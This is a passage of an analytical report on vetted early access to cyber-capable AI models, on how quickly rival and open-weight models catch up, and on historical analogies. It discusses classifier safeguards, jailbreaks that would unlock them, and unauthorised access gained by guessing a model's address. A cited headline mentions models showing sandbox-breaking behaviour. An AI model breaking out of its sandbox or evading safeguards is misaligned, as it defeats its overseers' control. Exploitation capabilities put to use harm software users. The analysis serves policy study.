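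The public was therefore without Fable for 19 days. With the original 63, that makes 82 days between April and July when vetted users had, or might have had, access to a Mythos-class model and the public had none. Anthropic could withdraw Fable on the day the order arrived because the model runs on servers it controls. Nobody could have recalled copies of the encryption program PGP that way.

After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security. The government will therefore be among the first to get access to a new capability, as governments were with radar and the atomic bomb, but this time its stated purpose is to test the models and their safeguards.

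### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI began screening security professionals in February 2026 under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and later offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the public version of the model. Its current programme, Daybreak, has thousands of members, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The Daybreak Blue tier is for defenders, and the Daybreak Red tier is for authorised attacks such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

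GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, began reaching customers on 3 September. Two days earlier, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws, to selected Daybreak Red customers. It planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Early users included Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. By default, they must connect from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what each user is allowed to do.

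OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse, so vetted users get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI also used it to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that these results have had little independent checking. Mozilla, however, gave a high severity rating to 81 Firefox flaws that the model found.

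### What the public versions leave out

The table gives the time from the start of vetted access to the release of a public version with safeguards.

| Model for vetted users | Who qualified | Vetted access began | Public version | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 50 Glasswing partners, about 200 from June | 7 April | Fable 5, 9 June | 63 days |
| Mythos 5 | users of Mythos Preview | 9 June | Fable 5, same day | none |
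| Mythos 5.1 | vetted organisations | 1 September | Fable 5.1, same day | none |
| GPT-6 Cyber | selected Daybreak Red customers | 5 November | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | none |
| Mythos 5.2 | vetted organisations | 9 November | Fable 5.2, same day | none |

The delay between vetted and public access has fallen to zero, but vetted users can still use AI models for tasks that the public versions will not perform. Similarly, only the American government received the sharpest images from the satellite GeoEye-1.

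Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. At launch they blocked attempts to build exploits and many requests to find flaws, which defenders make too. Anthropic deliberately set them to stop some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would slip through. It has since loosened them. Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, but still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

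The exclusive period for writing exploits with a Mythos model had not ended by 25 November, 232 days after Glasswing began. On that date, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still limited the model to vetted organisations. Exclusive access for finding flaws began to end sooner, on 9 November, after 216 days. Since then, companies that subscribe to Claude Enterprise have been able to run Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs, without going through the cyber vetting programme.

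Mythos 5.2 may not be much better at security work than Anthropic's ordinary models. In a company test using 1,829 published flaws, it rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a footnote, calls the two roughly equal on its other cyber tests. If that is right, vetted users mainly gain permission to do things that the public models refuse.

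A jailbreak can end vetted users' exclusive access. A narrow jailbreak, such as Amazon's, unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour for anyone who knew it, until Anthropic found and blocked it. By the end of June, no universal jailbreak was known for Fable 5, but Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. The exclusive period could also end if rival models reached the same level of capability without such safeguards.

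### Unauthorised users on the first day

A few people got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. They apparently guessed its web address from the way Anthropic names its other models, according to a Bloomberg report of 21 April relayed by The Next Web. They belonged to a private online group that collects information about unreleased models, and they proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that one was an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through one of its suppliers.

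On a strict definition, vetted users' exclusive access ended on the day of the announcement, several weeks after many of the partners had begun using the model. The breach did much less harm than the theft of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit, because the unauthorized users were using Anthropic's service and had no copy of the model to pass on. Bloomberg also reported that they had not used it for cyberattacks. But a foreign intelligence service that got in the same way would not have contacted a journalist, so there may have been other breaches.

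### What the partners did with the time

By 22 May, after about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla made 61 security fixes to its Firefox browser in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to Cyber Daily (2026). Mozilla credited the jump to its work with Anthropic and Mythos Preview.

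Repairs were much slower than discovery. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Specialists checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated, so the true number was probably closer to 3,900. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

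That figure is low partly because maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that nobody announced. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Serious flaws took them two weeks to fix on average. A longer head start would help these projects only if somebody also supplied more people or better tools for repairs.

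### Comparing partners with firms that had no access

Anthropic's figures don't show how many flaws its partners would have found without Mythos. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimated this by comparing 13 Glasswing firms, the twelve launch members (which include Anthropic itself) and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. He counted the flaws published in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and estimated

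$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\, G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$

Here $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws published for firm i in month t. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for each firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ for anything that affected all firms in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance variation. $G_{it}$ is 1 once a Glasswing firm has access and 0 otherwise. If both groups' disclosures had doubled, β would be about zero.

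Mosk found that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms (β = 0.784; $e^{0.784} \approx 2.19$), or roughly 36 more per firm each month. The two groups had not been measurably diverging before the launch, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier found no effect. Disclosures of severe flaws rose even faster than the total, so the increase did not come only from trivial ones.

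A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, gave an increase of only about 40%, with weaker statistical support. It had to stop in May because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June. In the first two months of access, the Glasswing firms were ahead of the Chinese firms by only about 27% and 68%, and most of the larger gains came later. The 40% figure therefore probably doesn't mean that the Chinese comparison overstates the effect threefold.

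The Glasswing firms' own teams account for only about a third of the rise in flaws found, which is a bigger problem for the claim that Mythos caused the increase. Their credited finds rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, which is strong evidence that access helped them. But reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, and independent researchers didn't have Mythos. Some of these reports may have come from Anthropic or other partners. Others probably came from people using public AI models on well-known American software, which would have raised the count even without Glasswing.

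Mosk also found that vendors did not take longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported through one long-running programme. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of a bottleneck, because his data include only flaws that somebody has fixed or published. The extra disclosures come to about 470 a month across all 13 firms, a small fraction of the 10,000 flaws that partners said they had found.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms' share. Most of that fall comes from the increase in disclosures, since a 120% rise would cut the share by 55% even if attackers exploited the same number of flaws as before. Mosk found no change in the number exploited, so the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, but there is no sign yet that attackers exploited fewer flaws.

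The paper is a single-author preprint. Anthropic chose which firms got access, so the results may not apply to smaller or less skilled organisations. The Chinese firms had their own AI models, so Mosk measured the advantage of Mythos over other AI tools. This is the right comparison for judging a head start, but it is of little use for judging the effect of AI as a whole. He could not see whether users installed the fixes.

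### A narrow start or wider access?

Anthropic justifies starting with a few organisations by arguing that no company in May had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Releasing a Mythos-class model without them would soon have made it much cheaper for almost anyone to attack flawed software. The first partners make operating systems, browsers and network equipment, so repairs to their code protect billions of people. The shortage of people to fix open-source flaws also supports a small start, since thousands more people looking for flaws would mostly have lengthened the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed.

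OpenAI has focused more on getting its tools to a larger number of defenders. It argues that attackers are already trying to misuse AI, so security researchers need to find and fix flaws first. It has also backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money. A rural water company is unlikely to be among any AI developer's first 50 partners, but it still has to defend itself. Some security researchers think even OpenAI is too strict, and told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

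Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than this suggests, and mostly about how quickly to widen access. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. On 6 October it opened its verification programme to applications at three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers at first.

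A narrow start is easiest to justify for writing exploits, which an attacker can use immediately. It is harder to justify for scanning one's own code, which Anthropic could perhaps have offered through Claude Security well before November. Permanently excluding Chinese firms also puts people outside China at risk. Tenda and TOTOLINK, two of the firms with the most published flaws in Mosk's Chinese group, make internet routers, and anyone who owns one is exposed to flaws the manufacturer hasn't found.

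## How quickly do rival and downloadable AI models catch up?

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a model with close to the same cyber capability. Open-weight models take longer, and in 2026 they have matched the cyber scores of closed models after roughly four to seven months. But in late October, more than six months after the Mythos announcement, the best open-weight model still scored below Mythos Preview.

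### A second developer in 16 days

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and a week later AISI reported that the model had completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10.

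With only ten runs each, a difference of one success means little. The two models' scores on AISI's hardest short tasks were also within the margin of error of each other. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of these tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March.

OpenAI must have done nearly all the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, so the 16-day gap measures how close two separate programmes were, not how long it takes to copy a model. The gap is three to eight weeks if counted from the Glasswing partners' first use of Mythos Preview, which was probably in March. Even that is far shorter than the 1.7 years it took for a second holder to emerge in the fastest of the six main past cases.

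GPT-5.5 went on general sale, but the public did not get all the capabilities that AISI had measured. Evaluators usually test closed models with the developer's outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, did this for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The results show what a developer or an unrestricted user could do with the model, while a member of the public would also have to get past the safeguards.

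By July, about three months after Mythos Preview appeared, four other closed models on general sale had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in six or seven of ten runs, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had also overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits.

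### Two ways to count an open-weight lag

Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date r and gets a score of s on some test. Let F(s) be the date on which a closed model first got that score. The lag at release is

$L_{\text{release}} = r - F(s)$

If no better open-weight model has appeared by a later date t, the lag on that date is

$L_{\text{today}} = t - F(s)$

The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI found its cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by a little over four months at release. If no better open-weight model had come out by mid-August, the lag would have grown to more than six months. If open-weight developers matched a four-month-old closed model once every four months, the lag on any given day would be between four and eight months.

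The gap can also be measured in points on a scale of ability. It can grow in points while shrinking in months, or the reverse, because closed models don't improve at a steady pace.

### What the studies found

AISI's main study of the question, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, dates from July. It tested models on 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding flaws and breaking ciphers. Models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, did about as well as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched a model released five months before it.

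AISI also ran models ten times each on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest cyber models even when new. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

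CAISI combined several tests into a single scale, on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but only level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability.

Epoch AI has a similar index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. On Epoch's cyber-only version of the index, the lag was six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3, Z.ai's later model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

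| Study | Open-weight model | Lag | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | its release |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months | its release |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | its release |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | its release |
| Edwards and Emberson, overall ability | leading models since January | 4 months | average over the period |
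| Mantell and Stewart, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

None of these figures is precise to the month. For example, Epoch AI scored the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 on its general index, but gives a range of 148 to 159 for the true value, which is wider than the 8-point gap. An average over several models is more reliable than any single comparison, but a one-month difference between two studies is probably not worth explaining.

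AISI's drop from 6–10 months to 4–7 is larger, and in Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the writer Jack Clark takes it to mean that the gap between the controllable frontier and freely available models is shrinking. In months, it is. In ability it may not be, because closed models have been improving faster. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months, a model L months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of

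$2^{L/D}$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The midpoint of the range for the lag was 8 months in 2025, so open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. In 2026 the midpoint fell to 5.5 months, but because task length was doubling faster, open-weight models could complete tasks only about 44% as long. These rough figures suggest that open-weight models reached each level sooner but got no closer to the best closed model of the day.

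### Why the lags differ

How closely open-weight models match the leading ones depends heavily on the task. They are strongest at recognising a flaw in code they are given. The security company AISLE gave eight models a piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight found the flaw, including a very small open-weight model, as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports. But AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing the right piece of code. On another of Anthropic's examples, one of the models that had passed the first test classified the faulty code as safe.

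Open-weight models are much weaker at turning a flaw into a working exploit. In a test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Anthropic's Opus models at finding one common type of flaw. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos stood out for generating exploits, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

The lag is longer on AISI's simulated networks than on its short tasks, but AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task. Clark prefers the second kind of explanation and thinks open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones.

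A different explanation is that Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced cyber requests, so the training data would contain few answers to them, and the resulting model would be weaker at cyber than at other tasks. The Decoder suggests this explanation for Kimi K3. A US government adviser has accused its developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling Fable. Distillation would also fit Epoch's finding of a longer lag for cyber than for general ability. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than on cyber, so distillation can't be the full explanation for open-weight models in general.

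The budget matters too. AISI allows every model the same number of tokens, but tokens from open-weight models are usually cheaper. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could therefore try V4-Pro about 71 times. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

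$1-(1-p)^n$

A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven. Repetition doesn't help with a step that a model can never do, and on a real network each failure might alert the defenders, which AISI's simulation doesn't allow for. Even so, comparing models at equal token limits probably understates what someone with a fixed sum of money can do with a cheap one. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW says in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) that cheaper models given more time now sometimes overtake the best ones, whereas six months earlier they would have got lost. AISI says that it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

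Counting from release dates, by contrast, tends to understate the lag. Every study in the table starts from a closed model's release, but developers have their models before then. Epoch thinks its own estimate may be too short for this reason, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

Most of the difference between CAISI's estimate of four months and Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for cyber may come from whether lag is measured at a model's release or today. Mantell and Stewart compared GLM-5.3 with closed models from six to seven months before October, but its lag was shorter on the day Z.ai released it.

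### Has an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level?

As of early December 2026, no open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's April level in published results from AISI, CAISI and Epoch, the latest of which dates from late October.

Kimi K3 came closest on simulated networks. Moonshot AI released it through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. TechInformed confirms that the company has since published them.

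| Test | Mythos Preview | Best open-weight result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, runs finished | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 (Kimi K3) |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 32.2% (Kimi K3) |
| CTF-Archive, 285 hard security puzzles | 65.6% | 39.3% (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch's cyber index | 165 | 160 (GLM-5.3) |

Kimi K3 is probably not as good as Mythos Preview, though the first row alone doesn't settle it. A model that could finish the attack 30% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of finishing it no more than once in ten runs. But Kimi K3 also reached only step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

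The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. If finishing the attack at all is enough, Kimi K3 caught up 100 days after the Mythos announcement, but no open-weight model had yet finished it as often as Mythos Preview did in April. A reliable attack tool is much more useful than one that usually fails, but an attacker who has time for many attempts may not need reliability.

ExploitBench, which measures how far models get in building exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives the clearest evidence of a gap. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the leading American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 gained it in none. The Mythos figure in the table comes from CAISI's separate test of GLM-5.2, but the two tests seem comparable because GLM-5.2 scored similarly in both (21.4% and 24.4%).

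Mythos Preview also changed. In May a later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and Anthropic gave that version to its partners too. CAISI may have tested this later version in July, in which case the table's second and third rows overstate the April model's strength. Claims about whether open-weight models have caught up with "Mythos" should therefore specify the version.

On Epoch's index the gap had narrowed to 5 points by October, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. By then, open-weight models had gone six and a half months without matching Mythos Preview, near the top of AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. If none has matched it since, its lead over them had lasted almost eight months by early December. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

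Developers' own claims suggest shorter lags than independent tests do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it two months behind at most. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of more than four months. CAISI used a private software test, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index but still trailed GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

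Open-weight models can be useful to attackers before they catch up, because their safeguards are weak. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals. But the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. That is far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people would have to rent servers to run it privately.

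### How a jump at the frontier reopens the gap

In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network that took specialists five months to build. It has much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the protected part of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to remain a challenge for much longer (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*).

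AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords. The test therefore doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company. These limits matter less for comparing Astra with Sol, but AISI would need to correct the mistake and repeat the test to know how large the difference between them is.

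An open-weight model that equalled GPT-5.6 Sol would have surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, ending the earlier head start on that test. It would presumably still fail every attempt at Zero Energy. Open-weight models were still improving and might soon close the earlier gap, but GPT-6 Astra opened a new one at a higher level. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027, citing a lag of four to six months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

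Easier tests can hide such a gap. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the two models on short tasks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 94% on simulated network attacks, and they scored 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Goryachev's *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), so that test can no longer measure how much better a later model is. An open-weight model could score within a few points of Astra on tests like these and still be unable to do what Astra did on Zero Energy.

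## Why did some advantages last longer, and which of the reasons hold for AI?

China put its first stealth aircraft into service 34 years after the United States did, while OpenAI came close to matching the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 16 days. Most of the causes that made past advantages last would slow a rival training its own AI model, but they do little against someone who has a copy of a finished one.

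### Scarce materials and computing power

Control of fissile material has kept nuclear weapons out of private hands for more than 81 years. It worked much less well against the Soviet Union, which found its own uranium. The advantage from stealth technology also lasted for decades, though it didn't depend on any ingredient as scarce as plutonium.

The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the processing power of specialised chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes how few companies supply it. Nvidia dominates chip design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, relying on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have reportedly brought in large numbers.

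The restrictions have also loosened. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain and AI researcher, pointed out in a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters then relied mainly on chips of that generation.

Chips and algorithms also keep improving, which makes a given level of AI capability cheaper to reach. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown find that these improvements let more developers afford capabilities that only the richest could afford before, but also let the largest investors reach higher performance.

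Suppose a rival can spend a fraction f of what the leader spent on a model, and the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of g every year. The rival can afford to match it after

$t = \dfrac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln g}$

years. Dotterrer says that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given performance roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a rival with a third of the leader's budget waits one year, and a rival with a tenth waits 2.1 years. Meanwhile the leader, with an unchanged budget, can train a model that would have cost three times as much a year earlier. It can therefore stay ahead even though every level it reaches soon becomes affordable to others.

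Dotterrer also reports that America's largest data-centre companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. By this formula, a developer with a fifth of the money would need almost 18 months to catch up, but Chinese open-weight models matched the cyber scores of closed ones after roughly four to seven months in 2026. Spending on data centres is only a rough guide to spending on one model, and chips improve as well as algorithms. Even so, the shorter delay suggests that followers also save money by learning from the leaders.

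Compute would produce longer leads if the cost of the best models rose faster than followers' budgets. If the next capability costs ten times as much as the last and a follower's budget only triples, a follower that could cover a third of the cost can now cover only a tenth, and its wait doubles from one year to two. Horowitz (2018) warned in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that compute costs might price out all but the wealthiest companies and countries. He also noted that a trained model needs far less computing power to run than to train. A shortage of chips can therefore delay a rival's training without stopping people from running a model that someone else has trained.

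### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Some skills are hard to put into words, so a spy can't find them in a document. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a bomb depends heavily on such tacit knowledge. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared it to riding a bicycle, which children don't learn from written instructions. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

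MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite the four years that the Soviet Union took to copy the American bomb, but making the plutonium could account for most of that time. The early failures at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, are a better test. Dennis (2013) writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Livermore's designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests fizzled, and one explosion failed to knock down the tower that held the device. But the designers were also trying new materials and methods, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation.

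Britain fits the theory badly because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain tested a bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes another challenge to the theory. Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they never had to build the bomb, which is where tacit knowledge should matter most. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it.

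Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think know-how protects modern weapons much better than it protected those of the early twentieth century. Their paper *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares Germany's battleships before the First World War with China's J-20 stealth fighter. They explained the argument in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*. An advanced weapon can have hundreds of thousands of components, and slightly impure metal in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of the wrong width may destroy it. Knowledge of how to avoid such faults is spread among so many people that no single defector could supply it. China had worked on this type of jet engine since the 1980s, but in 2019 its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

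The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that many important weapons are much easier to copy, such as ballistic and cruise missiles, which a wide range of industrial countries can make. The Gillis' argument is therefore strongest for weapons like the J-20, which need precise manufacturing across a large part of industry.

Training a leading AI model also takes experience that papers don't fully describe, such as working out why a run on thousands of chips has started to go wrong. But people who use the finished model don't need that experience. Similarly, Dennis describes how a common method of copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly, without the kind of skill needed to cast a turbine blade. Tacit knowledge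 may therefore help a developer keep its lead in building new models, but it does little to protect a model once its weights have leaked or been stolen.

### Having a capability and using it

A country can have a technology for years without using it well. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money and organisational change it requires. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was devoted to battleships and saw carriers mainly as bases for spotter planes. The United States and Japan used them as floating airfields. Although carriers were widely known by then, the Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

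Horowitz thought that if military AI grew out of commercial AI, it would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armies. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, disagree. They compare AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need changes in other technologies before they are fully useful. Russian forces jammed Japanese naval radio as early as 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for its armed forces to make full use of electricity. Russia kept up with Britain in adopting submarines, which suggests that its armed forces weren't slow to adopt every new technology.

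Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI could strengthen armies that are already strong, if they can draw on a large civilian AI industry. They add that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s, though that date rests on one historical case. The US Defense Department is trying to move much faster and has ordered its forces to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

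These theories are about large organisations, but many of the attackers that Project Glasswing is meant to get ahead of are small. A criminal gang that downloads a capable model doesn't have to retrain officers or build an industry. A hospital defending itself with AI has to buy it, test it and find people to run it, without interrupting patient care. Slow adoption can therefore make a head start less useful, because it delays defenders more than attackers.

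### Close rivals and proof that it works

An advantage tends to be short-lived when a rival already has most of the necessary skills, as Soviet nuclear physicists and the MIT researchers behind RSA did. But it can still last if a skilled rival decides not to compete, as when Germany's air ministry closed its centimetre-wave radar laboratories.

The leading AI developers are both skilled and determined to compete. Dotterrer argues that their ideas spread in weeks or months, through papers, open-weight models and researchers who move between countries. The number of AI papers posted to the main preprint server rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. Secrecy might not slow this spread much. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how secrets leaked from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI project's key ideas would get out even with security as tight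 as at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

Proof that a technology works helps a rival catch up mainly when doubt was holding the rival back. That proof is sometimes the most useful thing a rival can learn, and Soviet leaders got it from Hiroshima. The Gulf War of 1991 showed everyone that stealth aircraft worked, but China still took another 26 years to put one into service.

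Something similar happened with AI models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Dotterrer says rivalled the best American systems. DeepSeek had probably been working on the problem already, so OpenAI's announcement may only have confirmed that DeepSeek's approach was on the right path.

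### What use gives away

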